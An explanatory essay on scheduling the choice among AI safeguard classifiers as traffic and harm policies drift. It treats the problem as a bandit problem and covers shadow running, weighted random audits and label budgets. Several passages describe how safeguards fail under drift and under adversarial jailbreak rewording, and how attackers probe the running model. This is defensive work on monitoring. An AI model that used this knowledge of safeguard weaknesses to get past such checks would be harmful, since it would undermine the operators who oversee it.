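# Scheduling exploration and exploitation when choosing among AI safeguard models under distribution drift

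## Why the best safeguard model changes, and what a selection schedule does

A safeguard model is a classifier that detects harmful prompts, responses or actions so that the system around it can block them or send them to a person for review. Companies that offer chatbots and AI agents run safeguard models on users' inputs, the main model's outputs, or both. Several developers now publish safeguard models, so an operator has to choose among them. One choice is often not enough, because the best model can change as the traffic and the rules about what counts as harmful change. A selection schedule is a plan for when to compare the models, how long to run the winner, and what should prompt a new comparison.

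Suppose the operator of a general-purpose chatbot has four candidate safeguard models. Each user prompt needs a verdict before the chatbot answers, and only one model's verdict counts. The model now running is the incumbent, and the other three are challengers. Real systems can be more elaborate. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to find content in sensitive areas such as biology, then passes that content to a slower reasoning model. The single-model arrangement is simpler, so this section starts with it.

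### What the candidates take in and put out

Suppose the operator's first candidate is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released with open weights in two sizes. It takes a written policy and the content to check. The policy also sets the form of the output, which can be a bare 0 or 1, a category, or a verdict with a short rationale. Because the policy is part of the input, the operator can change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that the model may need more time and computing power than an ordinary classifier, and that a classifier trained on thousands of examples of one task will probably beat it on that task.

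Llama Guard 4, from Meta, has its categories built in. *Protect* (2025), a paper on safeguards for companies, describes it as a 12-billion-parameter classifier that accepts text and images and follows the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry body. The third candidate, Qwen3Guard, comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its main version reads a prompt, or a prompt with its response, and returns a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, along with a category of harm. The operator chooses whether "controversial" counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

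The fourth candidate is OpenAI's omni-moderation. The operator can download the other three models, but omni-moderation is available only as a hosted service, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*.

A false positive is a safe item that the model flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Suppose 1,000 prompts arrive and 70 are harmful, about the proportion of toxic prompts in ToxicChat, a public test set of real messages to a chatbot demo. A candidate model catches 56 of the 70 and wrongly flags 30 of the 930 safe prompts. It makes 44 errors, so its accuracy is 95.6%, but a model that called every prompt safe would score 93% without catching any harmful ones.

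For this reason, most published comparisons use F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 56 of 86, or 65%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the model flags, here 56 of 70, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), here about 72 on a scale of 0 to 100. The useless model has an F1 of zero. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although for many operators a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

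Published "accuracy" figures also depend on how accuracy is defined. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard has a "multi-policy accuracy" of only 43.6%. The test applies several policies to each item and counts the item as correct only if the model gets all of them right.

### What can change

Drift is change over time in the traffic or in what counts as harmful. The traffic changes when the operator opens the service in a new country, or when a new jailbreak (a wording designed to get past safety measures) spreads on a forum. The model then receives a different mix of prompts, but the correct verdict on any given prompt is the same. If the operator admits teenagers to the service, or a new law bans some category of content, what counts as harmful changes, and the same prompt can require a different verdict.

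Even gpt-oss-safeguard, which is built to follow written rules, can perform poorly after the second sort of change. Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing safeguard model, reports two tests of this. When the testers added new rules for an online shop, gpt-oss-safeguard's errors were mostly misses, with a precision of 0.99 but a recall of only 0.64. When they widened or narrowed existing categories, its errors were mostly false alarms, with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.52. These are small custom benchmarks from a rival developer, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the finding that the type of error depended on how the rules had changed.

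A vendor can also replace the model behind a hosted interface. The operator's past measurements of that candidate then describe the old model, even though the prompts, the rules and the other three candidates have not changed.

Each of these changes makes a different part of the operator's evidence unreliable, so it matters which one has happened. After a change in traffic, the old labels (trusted verdicts, usually human, on whether an item was harmful) are still correct, but the prompts they describe no longer represent current traffic. After a change in the rules, some of the old labels are wrong. After a change at the vendor, both the labels and the prompts are still usable, so the operator can run the stored prompts through the new version and score it again at little cost.

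Drift also varies in its timing. It can be abrupt, as when a jailbreak template goes viral overnight. It can be gradual, as when users shift from asking questions to delegating tasks so slowly that each month's traffic looks much like the last. It can also recur, as when students return each September or an election season begins. Recurring drift is a reason to keep candidates that lost, since the conditions that once favoured them may return.

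### Rankings depend on the data

These changes matter for the choice only if they hurt some candidates more than others, and the published comparisons suggest that they do. The *YuFeng-XGuard* tests cover three of the operator's four candidates, and the table gives these models' F1 scores for classifying prompts. S-Eval is a test set built around a detailed list of risks. The over-refusal set checks whether a model blocks safe prompts that look dangerous.

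| Test set | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval | 85.4 | 60.4 | 72.7 | 86.6 |
| ToxicChat | 71.0 | 42.6 | 81.3 | 63.7 |
| Over-refusal | 5.8 | 34.0 | 21.5 | 10.0 |
| Average of ten sets | 77.2 | 68.1 | 78.1 | 77.7 |

On S-Eval, gpt-oss-safeguard leads Qwen3Guard in loose mode by 12.7 points, but on ToxicChat it trails by 10.3. Their averages over ten test sets differ by less than one point, so an operator who looked only at the averages would think the two perform about equally well. Llama Guard 4 has the lowest average of the three models but the best result on the over-refusal set. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar pattern on other data. Llama Guard 3 and 4 did well on a test of over-refusal, with accuracies of 94.80% and 93.21%, but lagged on test sets that mix safe and harmful items.

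In the comparison with Qwen3Guard, the testers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the labelling standards they had written for their own model's training data, which follow the S-Eval list of risks. A policy written for ToxicChat might have narrowed the gap on that dataset. The reversal is therefore evidence about two models in particular configurations, and operators also choose between models configured in particular ways.

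The two modes of Qwen3Guard offer a cleaner comparison because they use the same network, are tested on the same prompts, and differ only in how they count a "controversial" verdict. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), strict mode scores 91.4 against the other mode's 76.0 on Aegis, a test set with strict labelling rules, but 68.9 against 82.8 on the more permissive ToxicChat. The ranking reverses because the test sets define harm differently, not because one mode has more knowledge or skill. An operator who tightened or relaxed the rules could expect the better mode to change in the same way.

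A change in traffic alone can also reverse a ranking. The same report breaks down one multilingual test set by language. On the English prompts, WildGuard, an older safeguard model from the Allen Institute for AI, scores 93.9 and the loose Qwen3Guard-8B scores 74.8. On the Arabic prompts, WildGuard scores 17.3 and the loose Qwen3Guard-8B scores 43.5. An operator with mostly English-speaking users would have been right to choose WildGuard over that version of Qwen3Guard, but should have switched if enough of its traffic became Arabic, for example after a successful launch in Egypt.

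Subject matter has a comparable effect. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of prompts and responses full of financial, medical and legal jargon. Llama Guard 3 beat the defensive version of Aegis-Guard by 98.9 to 77.7 on prompts from HarmBench, a general set of harmful requests, but lost by 71.1 to 82.9 on the specialist prompts. Language models labelled the specialist set and human experts checked only the financial part, but Llama Guard 3 lost on that part too, by 74.3 to 84.8. OpenAI's moderation service scored 79.0 on OpenAI's own published test set and 0.5 on the specialist prompts.

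Artificial Analysis, which ran its tests in partnership with NVIDIA, a maker of safeguard models, also concluded that no single model is best for every product. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten safeguard models and found that the winner depended entirely on the evaluation metric. The top scores can also be very close. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the best model averaged 84.91 and the runner-up 84.83, so a modest change in the data could reverse their order.

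### How much a model can lose

A change in ranking can matter to the operator because, as the measured losses show, it isn't safe to assume that every candidate still works tolerably well.

In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) trained a detector of self-harm content on posts from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers. On held-out posts from the same forums, it reached 97.15% accuracy, 98.13% precision and 96.03% recall. On 20,000 items from their organisation's internal logs of conversations with language models, accuracy rose to 99.35%, but precision fell to 30.19% and recall to 35.96%.

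The rates imply that about 89 of the 20,000 items concerned self-harm, and that the detector caught 32 of them, missed 57, and raised 74 false alarms. Accuracy mostly reflected how rare the harmful items were. The paper reports an F1 of 16.42, but its precision and recall give about 33. The true losses may have been worse, since Zhang and Ren kept only items on which all five annotators agreed, and those are likely to be easier.

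The fall could have two causes. The logs covered far more topics than the forums, and they contained machine-written text. To isolate the second cause, Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the original Reddit test posts. The subject and the proportion of harmful posts stayed the same, but recall dropped from 96.03% to 69.85%, while precision hardly changed. When they retrained the detector with false alarms from the logs, it reached 82.18% precision and 93.26% recall on the log data. Retraining produced a better candidate, but someone had to label live traffic to find out that it was needed.

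Deliberately rewording prompts can do similar damage. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on only the plain prompts in WildGuardMix, a collection that also includes adversarial prompts, which are reworded to evade a safeguard. The model's accuracy was 0.785 on 8,584 plain prompts and 0.591 on 6,404 adversarial ones. It had to choose among 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for types of risk, so some of its errors were harmful prompts assigned to the wrong type of risk. The drop in accuracy could be smaller or larger if the model only had to classify prompts as safe or harmful.

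Commercial products have shown the same weakness. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the group CeSIA, describes tests from early 2025 in which specialised safeguards recognised some familiar jailbreaks but failed almost completely on others. General-purpose language models did better overall when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, which suggests that operators can also consider them as candidates.

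All of these experiments compare one data set with another. They show how much a model's performance can drop when the data change, but not how quickly live traffic moves from one condition to the other. That speed determines how often an operator needs to re-evaluate the models.

### The operator's choice as a bandit problem

The multi-armed bandit is a standard mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It is named after slot machines and imagines a gambler facing a row of them, each with an unknown payout rate, who learns about a machine only by playing it. In the operator's case, the four candidates are the machines, or "arms", each prompt is a round, and a correct verdict is the reward.

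Exploitation means using the model that looks best on the evidence so far. Exploration means using other models for some rounds to learn more about them. An operator who only exploits may stay with a mediocre model because the best one did badly by chance on its first day. Drift increases this risk, since a model that really was worse in spring may have become the best by autumn, and an operator who never retests it won't notice. An operator who explores all the time learns a lot about the models but lets inferior ones judge many prompts.

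Regret measures how well an operator has struck this balance. It is the reward that the best single arm would have earned over the whole period, minus the reward that the operator actually earned. If the best candidate is right on 95% of prompts and the operator runs one that is right on 93%, the regret after 10,000 prompts is about 200 extra errors.

That definition has a weakness when the best arm changes. Suppose candidate A is 95% accurate for the first 5,000 prompts and 90% accurate for the next 5,000, while candidate B does the reverse. Running either one throughout produces about 750 errors, so an operator who runs only A has zero regret against the best single candidate, even though A was the wrong choice half the time. Dynamic regret compares the operator with someone who always runs the candidate that is best at that moment. That person would make about 500 errors, so the operator's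 dynamic regret is about 250. Dynamic regret is the relevant measure for a schedule under drift.

The gambler sees at once whether a slot machine has paid out, but when a safeguard model passes a prompt, the operator has to pay for a human label to find out whether the verdict was right. The operator also learns more from one label than the gambler does from one pull. If all four candidates have scored the same prompt, a single label shows which of them were right.

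Skalse and colleagues study a problem with both features. At each step, their algorithm either acts or requests the correct label, and it learns nothing from its actions. It requests labels at random, at a rate that falls as the planned stream gets longer. For a million items, it requests about one label per hundred items. They prove that its expected regret grows no faster than the number of items raised to the power two-thirds, so the average regret per item shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. Their arms are different thresholds for one classifier rather than different classifiers, and their benchmark is the best single threshold for the whole stream. The result makes it plausible that sparse, random labelling can guide an operator's choice, but it gives no guarantee on dynamic regret.

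### One cycle of the schedule

The schedule alternates between an exploration phase and an exploitation phase. Theory and related experiments support many of its parts, but no published study appears to have tested the whole cycle on safeguard models.

It begins with the identification phase. The operator draws a random sample of live prompts and has all four candidates score each one. The challengers are in shadow running, which means that nobody acts on their verdicts. The incumbent's verdicts still determine what happens to each prompt, so users notice nothing. People then label the sample, and the operator counts each candidate's errors against the labels. The phase ends when one candidate is clearly ahead, or when the labeling budget runs out and the operator has to go with the best guess.

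The winner becomes the incumbent, and the running phase starts. The incumbent now screens all the traffic, and the operator can switch off the challengers to save computing power. Labelling continues at a much lower rate through audits, in which people check the incumbent by labelling a small sample of live traffic drawn with known probabilities. The sample has to include prompts that the incumbent passed as well as those it flagged, because flagged prompts alone would not reveal its misses.

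The running phase can end on a date fixed in advance, or earlier if audits suggest that the incumbent's accuracy has fallen. A fall is a reason to compare the candidates again but not yet to replace the incumbent, because the traffic may have become harder for all four and the incumbent may still be the best. A challenger may also have overtaken the incumbent even if the incumbent's accuracy holds steady, and audits of the incumbent alone cannot detect this. A schedule therefore needs a planned end to the running phase as well as an alarm for falling accuracy.

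The operator then returns to the identification phase with fresh prompts and any old labels that are still valid. If this phase is too short, the operator may choose a model that scored best by chance. If it is too long, the operator pays for labels that no longer affect the decision, and the earliest ones may describe traffic the system no longer receives. If the running phase is too short, the operator spends most of the budget on comparisons, and if it is too long, the operator keeps using an outdated model.

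## Deciding what to measure and which verdicts to label

In the identification phase, the operator counts each candidate's errors and picks the candidate with the fewest. This count gives a missed harmful item and a false alarm equal weight, which few operators would accept. It also leaves out errors in verdicts that nobody checked. Before planning the phases, the operator therefore has to decide how much weight to give each type of error and which verdicts people will label.

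### Turning errors into a loss

Suppose 10,000 items arrive and 100 of them are harmful. Model A misses 20 of the harmful items and raises 50 false alarms. Model B misses 60 and raises 10. Each makes 70 errors, so both have an accuracy of 99.3%. If a miss is as bad as five false alarms, model A's weighted loss is 5 × 20 + 50 = 150, and model B's is 5 × 60 + 10 = 310.

The number five is a judgement about consequences, but the operator may not need to settle it exactly. Model A makes 40 fewer misses than B and 40 more false alarms, so A is better whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. A more cautious model C might miss 10 items and raise 150 false alarms. C makes 10 fewer misses than A but raises 100 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who is confident that a miss is between three and eight times as bad as a false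 alarm can choose A without a more exact figure.

A also scores higher than B on F1, by about 70 to 53, but the theory of sequential choice uses a sum of losses on single items, and F1 is not such a sum. *Prediction Learning and Games*, a standard textbook on that theory, scales each loss to lie between 0 and 1. The operator can do the same by dividing each loss by five, which gives a loss of 1 for a miss, 0.2 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct verdict.

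The weighted loss depends on how common harmful items are. Model A misses 20% of harmful items and flags about 0.5% of safe ones, while model B misses 60% and flags about 0.1%. If those rates stay fixed but harmful items become rarer, false alarms make up more of the loss. If a miss counts as much as five false alarms, the two models tie when about 20 items in 10,000 are harmful, and B is better below that. The best model can therefore change even if neither model gets better or worse at recognising harm. For the same reason, the loss on a test set in which half the items are harmful is a poor estimate of the loss on live traffic.

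Some operators would rather limit the error rate than assign a loss to each error. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) studies a hospital that can either pay for a test or predict from a patient's features whether the patient is sick. With high probability, its method keeps the share of wrong predictions below a chosen limit throughout, and it mainly tests patients near the boundary between sick and healthy. The number of extra tests, compared with a hospital that already knew how features relate to illness, grows only with the square root of the number of patients. The guarantee assumes an unchanging patient population, so it does not carry over to drifting traffic. The limit also counts false positives and false negatives equally.

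### Shadow running

In shadow running, one label scores every candidate's verdict, so 1,000 labels give the operator 4,000 scored verdicts on four candidates. The comparison causes no extra errors for users.

The operator still pays for labels and computing. The exploration cost, c, is the cost of examining one item in the identification phase, measured in classification errors (here, false alarms). If a label costs $1 and the operator would pay $2 to avoid a false alarm, c is 0.5 plus the cost of computing. Labelling 1,000 items then costs as much as 500 errors. Running A instead of B saves only 160 errors over 10,000 items, but 16,000 over a million, so the comparison may be worthwhile only for a large service.

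Shadow running also protects the comparison from some labelling mistakes. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 1% of the safe items, 99 in all, as harmful. Nearly all of them count as misses for both A and B, which raises the models' losses to about 642 and 804. The difference is 162, close to the true difference of 160. The operator can still rank the models but would greatly overestimate how much harm gets through.

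Theorists call this kind of problem "prediction with expert advice." A forecaster repeatedly chooses which of several experts to follow, then finds out how all of them did. A standard method gives each expert a weight, cuts the weight after each loss, and chooses an expert at random in proportion to the weights. With K candidates as the experts and T items, its regret against the best single candidate is at most on the order of √(T ln K).

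That method needs a label for every item. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, study a forecaster who learns the right answer only by asking for it and cannot ask often. For an operator who can afford about q labels, the textbook's version of the method works as follows:

1. For each item, choose a candidate at random in proportion to the weights and act on its verdict.
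2. Toss a biased coin that calls for a label with probability q/T.
3. If the coin calls for a label, score every candidate, divide each loss by q/T, and lower the weights accordingly. Otherwise leave the weights alone.

The expected regret is at most T × √(2 ln K / q). Dividing by T gives the average regret per item, which depends on the number of labels but not on the amount of traffic. A service with a hundred times as many users can therefore get the same average guarantee with the same number of labels. The method is also close to the best possible. With two options and losses of 0 or 1, no method that uses at most q labels can guarantee a regret below 0.14 × T/√q.

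These formulas are less helpful for setting a budget. For a million items, four candidates and 10,000 labels, the bound on regret is about 0.017 per item on the 0-to-1 scale. Model A loses 0.0030 per item and model B loses 0.0062, so the guarantee would hold even if the operator always ran the worse of the two. Lowering the bound below the difference between the two models' losses would take about 270,000 labels. The textbook also gives a tighter bound for cases where the best candidate loses little. Without its constant factors, that bound is about 0.0037 per item here, still slightly more than the difference. Both bounds cover the worst possible sequence of items, and ordinary traffic should be easier.

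The coin flip matters because a predictable labelling schedule can fail badly. If people label only the traffic from weekday mornings, the operator won't learn that a model fails at night. Random timing prevents this even when the operator doesn't know when failures occur. Some methods also choose the most informative items to label. In simulations with 50,000 items, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) found that such a method had only slightly more regret than a forecaster that saw every label. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that adapting the labelling rate cannot improve their worst-case guarantee.

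An operator may not want to change models from one item to the next. The textbook describes a "lazy" version that draws a new candidate only after receiving a label, so it switches at most once per label. The same regret bound holds if the traffic does not react to the operator's choices, but attackers who probe the incumbent would violate that condition. The bounds for both versions measure regret against the best single candidate over the whole period, so neither limits dynamic regret.

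If running every challenger on every item takes too much compute, the operator can run some of them. *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) analyses a forecaster that may consult only M of N experts in each round. The regret bound over T rounds is of order √((N/M) T ln N), so consulting two of four candidates instead of all four raises the bound by a factor of about 1.4.

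Even full shadow running can make a challenger look better than it will once attackers target it, because the incumbent influences the traffic. Attackers keep rewording prompts until they get past the incumbent, so the sample may contain many prompts designed to fool that model and few designed to fool the challengers.

### When only the running model's verdict is available

Sometimes the operator sees only the verdict of the model that decided the item. For example, a privacy rule may forbid sending prompts to a second vendor or storing them for later. This is a true bandit problem, because the operator can learn about a challenger only by letting it judge real traffic.

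Suppose A is the incumbent and the operator tries B on 5,000 items. Model B's loss is higher than A's by 0.016 false alarms per item, so the trial adds about 80 to the expected loss, on top of the price of the labels. Each label also scores only one model instead of four, so an operator with 1,000 labels and four candidates would have 250 verdicts on each.

The textbook proves that for any bandit method, some sequence of losses causes regret of at least about 0.14 × √(TK), even if the forecaster sees the chosen option's loss after every round. With expert advice, the corresponding term is √(T ln K), so the number of candidates matters much more in a bandit problem. Ignoring constants, the bandit term is about 1.7 times the expert-advice term for four candidates and 2.6 times for twenty.

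Operators can often avoid this problem by keeping the text of the labelled items, if they are allowed to, and running the other candidates on it afterwards. They can then use each label to score all the candidates again. This works less well for a safeguard on an AI agent's actions. The agent may try something else after a block, so the later actions on record depend on which safeguard was running.

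### When people review only blocked items

Many services already have people who review blocked items, perhaps because users appeal. Their verdicts are not enough to compare models, because these reviewers never see the harmful items that a model failed to block. In the example, A blocks 130 items, 80 of them correctly (62%), and B blocks 50, 40 of them correctly (80%). An operator who looked only at the blocked items would choose B, although B's weighted loss is more than twice A's.

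Shadow running does not solve this if people still label only what the incumbent blocked. A challenger could agree with A on all 130 blocked items and also catch the 20 harmful items that A misses. The two models would still have identical records on the reviewed items, however long the comparison ran. These labels take little extra work because the review happens anyway, but they cannot show the challenger's main advantage.

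*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) named this kind of feedback "apple tasting". A learner accepts or rejects each item, and finds out whether the decision was right only after accepting. Similarly, someone who discards an apple without tasting it never learns whether it was good. For a safeguard model, flagging an item for review corresponds to tasting an apple, and letting an item through corresponds to discarding one.

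In theory, misses are harder to control than false alarms when a learner sees labels only for the items it flags, which is called apple-tasting feedback. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate a result from Helmbold's group that a learner that sees every label and makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses over T items can be converted into one that uses apple-tasting feedback and makes at most M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) mistakes in expectation. With 10,000 items, 50 false alarms and 4 misses, the bound rises from 54 mistakes to 450. The false alarms still contribute 50, but the misses contribute 400 because the learner can repeat a miss many times before finding out about it.

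That result applies when one of the learner's candidate rules is always right, but no safeguard model is. Raman and colleagues also give a method for experts that all make mistakes. It sometimes flags an item at random, even when every expert would let it through, and uses what it learns to correct the experts' weights. Its regret is at most 3√(T ln K), the same order as with full feedback. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* later showed that a learner does not need randomness, but again only if some rule is always right.

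For a million items and four candidates, the method's recommended setting would force about 830 extra flags. If each flag blocks an item, almost all of these blocks would affect harmless users. An operator has a better option than the apple taster, because a person can read an item the safeguard let through without blocking it.

### Correcting the bias with random audits

Suppose people review every blocked item and audit a random 10% of the items that the incumbent lets through. If A is the incumbent, they label its 130 blocked items and about 987 of the other 9,870, and on average they find 2 of its 20 misses. If B is the incumbent, they find about 6 of its 60 misses.

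Adding up the errors in these labels undercounts misses, because reviewers saw every false alarm but only a tenth of the misses. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by dividing the loss on each labelled item by the item's probability of being labelled. Blocked items had a probability of 1, so their losses stay the same, while items that passed had a probability of 0.1, so their losses count ten times.

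| Labels used | Average estimated loss of A | Average estimated loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked items only | 50 | 10 |
| Blocked items and the 10% audit, unweighted | 60 | 40 |
| Blocked items and the 10% audit, weighted | 150 | 310 |

Without the weights, B still appears better even after the audit. With them, the estimates equal the true losses on average, because an item with loss x and labelling probability p adds x/p to the total with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages to x. The label-efficient forecaster divides by q/T for the same reason.

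The correction also works with shadow running. The operator divides every candidate's loss on an item by that item's labelling probability, whichever model's verdict set the probability. The probabilities can differ between groups of items, so people might label 10% of the passed items that at least one challenger flagged and 1% of those that every candidate passed. But every item must have a nonzero chance of being labelled, and the operator must record that chance when drawing the sample. User complaints cannot replace the audit, because nobody knows how likely a given miss was to produce a complaint.

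An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. A 10% audit has about a 12% chance of finding none of A's 20 misses, in which case A's estimated loss is 50 instead of 150. With a 1% audit, that chance is about 82%, and finding a single miss raises the estimate to 550. The audit rate chosen for monitoring therefore partly determines how long to collect labels before trusting the total.

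### When labels arrive late

Difficult items may need a specialist or a second opinion, and the labels can take days or weeks. The operator is then comparing the candidates on old traffic. If each candidate's accuracy can change by up to 0.1 percentage points a day, the gap between two candidates can shrink by up to 0.2 points a day, so a 2-point lead may be gone after ten days.

Late labels cost no more to buy, but the operator may run the wrong model while waiting for them. If a service handles 100,000 items a day and runs B when A is better, each day of delay adds about 1,600 to the loss. Skalse and colleagues describe how to adapt their method to delayed labels, but those labels still describe older traffic.

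Labels that arrive early may also be unrepresentative. Reviewers settle obvious cases first, so a comparison made halfway through a batch will contain too many easy items. The operator can avoid this by grouping items by arrival day and waiting until each day's sample is fully labeled. Saving each candidate's verdict when it is made also helps, in case a vendor changes its model before the labels come in.

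In some products, a person can label an item before the verdict takes effect, for example when an agent's payment waits for approval. The label then prevents an error as well as providing information. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) analyses a learner that can query the best action in a limited number of rounds and gets feedback only in those rounds. For a million items and four candidates, the learner's regret bound falls from about 28,000 with 10,000 queries to about 280 with 100,000. When labels come after the verdict, the same tenfold increase in labels shrinks the bound only by a factor of about three.

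The advantage depends on how much the operator loses by pausing. In the problem that Skalse and colleagues study, the learner earns nothing for an item when it asks for the label. An operator whose users can wait for approval is closer to the best-action case. A chatbot that must answer within seconds cannot hold a prompt for a reviewer, so its operator must learn from labels that arrive after the verdict.

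## Finding the most accurate model with few labels

Once the operator has a loss to minimise and a way to draw labels without bias, they must decide how many items to label and which ones. The answer depends mainly on how close the candidate models are in performance. The arithmetic is simplest for plain accuracy and needs only small changes for a weighted loss.

The identification phase can run as follows:

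1. Write down the smallest lead that would justify a switch, the acceptable chance of a wrong choice, and the largest number of labels to buy.
2. Draw a random sample of recent items.
3. Run every remaining candidate on each item and save the verdicts.
4. Have people label the items that can separate the candidates.
5. Drop any candidate that is clearly behind the leader.
6. Stop when only one candidate is left, when no other candidate could beat the leader by more than the lead from step 1, or when the labels run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

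### Why small gaps are expensive

A candidate's accuracy on a sample differs from its true accuracy by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the accuracy measured on n independent items is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% and solving for n gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). With 95% confidence, the operator needs about 740 labels to estimate an accuracy to within 5 points, and about 18,400 to estimate it to within 1 point.

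The number of labels needed grows as one over the square of the accuracy gap because a real lead grows faster than chance variation. If A is 2 points more accurate than B, its lead grows on average by two correct verdicts per hundred labeled items. Chance also moves the lead up and down, but these movements partly cancel, so their typical size grows only with √n, where n is the number of labeled items. The lead stands out from the noise once n exceeds some multiple of 1/gap², so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed.

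Successive elimination is a standard algorithm that uses Hoeffding's inequality to decide when to drop candidates. After each batch of labels, the operator puts an interval around each candidate's measured accuracy and drops any candidate whose interval lies entirely below the leader's. The intervals must be wide enough that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true accuracies at every check. Four candidates and ten planned checks require 40 intervals, which changes the ln(40) in the formula to ln(1,600). A candidate 10 points behind the leader then drops out after roughly 1,500 items, but separating two candidates that are 2 points apart takes roughly 37,000. Having 40 candidates instead of four raises these figures by only about a third, so the operator can reasonably enter several thresholds or policies for the same model as separate candidates.

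An operator who stops the first time an ordinary 95% interval shows a clear lead, without correcting for the number of checks, will choose wrongly more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance for random error to produce a false lead. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, avoid this with confidence sequences, intervals that hold at all times simultaneously. The operator can then check after every label, but this freedom makes the intervals wider than they need to be. In a simulation from an earlier version of the paper, sequences with a 95% target contained the true value throughout in 98.8% of 1,000 trials.

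Theorists call the task of this phase best-arm identification. Unlike in an ordinary bandit problem, only the final choice counts. In the fixed-confidence version, the operator sets an acceptable probability of error and collects labels until the evidence is strong enough to meet it, using as few as possible. In the fixed-budget version, the operator sets the number of labels and tries to minimize the probability of a wrong choice.

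A pure fixed-confidence rule never finishes if two candidates are equally good. The earlier version of the paper tests six designs for handling support tickets, two of which tied for the best score. Runs used the full limit of 500 steps on average, even when people checked half of the cases. By then the procedure picked one of the two best designs in 75% to 85% of runs, depending on how often people checked. Choosing between those two would have gained nothing, so the procedure above needs both a smallest useful lead and a cap on labels.

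### Comparing candidates on the same items

Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative intervals because it uses only the fact that each score lies between 0 and 1. Computing a separate interval for each candidate also leaves out the fact that the candidates judged the same items. An operator who takes both points into account needs far fewer labels.

Suppose A is right on 95% of items and B on 93%. The operator wants a test that, if the two were equally accurate, would declare A better at most 5% of the time, and that detects the real 2-point lead 90% of the time. The standard approximation for the sample size is

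n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × variance / gap²,

where the two numbers in brackets correspond to the 5% and the 90%.

If the operator tests the candidates on separate samples, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.113. The operator then needs about 2,400 labels for each model, or 4,800 in total.

Now suppose both candidates judge the same items and disagree on 6% of them. Each verdict is either "harmful" or "safe", so when the candidates disagree, exactly one of them is right. A is 2 points more accurate, so A alone is right on 4% of all items and B alone on 2%. On the other 94%, they are both right or both wrong, so those items add nothing to the difference. The variance of the difference is 0.06 − 0.02², or about 0.06, and the formula gives about 1,280 items.

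Only about 77 of those items need labels. The operator can see which items the candidates disagree on before labeling, and labeling any other item wouldn't change the difference in their accuracy. If the candidates were equally accurate, each would be right on about half of the 77 disagreements, and A would be right on 47 or more less than 5% of the time. With the accuracies above, A is right on about 51 on average and reaches 47 in nearly 90% of trials.

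Sharing items helps more when the candidates make the same mistakes. If A and B made mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 11% of items, and the operator would need about 2,400 shared items, as many as each model needs with separate samples. But only the 270 or so items on which they disagree would need labels, so most of the saving in labels would remain.

The operator can measure how often two candidates disagree without any labels. If they disagree on 0.3% of items, their accuracy cannot differ by more than 0.3 percentage points. If that is below the smallest useful lead, the operator can skip the comparison and choose the cheaper or faster model.

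Comparing two models by weighted loss also requires labels only for the items on which they disagree, because models that give the same verdict on an item have the same loss whatever the right answer is. In the discussion of losses, one model missed 20 harmful items and raised 50 false alarms per 10,000 items, and another missed 60 and raised 10. If the first flags everything that the second flags, they disagree on 80 items, of which 40 are harmful and 40 are safe. If a miss counts as five false alarms, labelling those 80 items shows that the first model's loss is lower by 5 × 40 − 40 = 160, the same difference that labelling all 10,000 would show.

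With more than two candidate models, an item needs a label if any two of them disagree on it. Dropping a poor candidate therefore saves labels as well as computation, because people no longer have to label items on which only that candidate differed from the rest.

A service that receives 100,000 items a day gets 1,280 of them in under 20 minutes, but a sample from those minutes would represent only that period. Sampling 1,280 items over a full week covers nights and weekends without more labels, although the result is an average over a week in which the traffic may have changed.

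### What labels on disagreements leave out

The 77 labels show that A is about 2 points more accurate than B, but not whether their accuracies are 95% and 93% or 55% and 53%. Either pair could produce the same disagreements, with the same model right in each. If a new jailbreak gets past both candidates, both classify the prompts as safe, so nobody labels them.

An operator who needs to know the best candidate's absolute accuracy must also label a random sample of the items on which the candidates agree. For a model that is about 95% accurate, 300 random labels give the accuracy to within about 2.5 points, and about 1,800 give it to within 1 point. Measuring the best candidate's accuracy can therefore take more labels than identifying which candidate is best.

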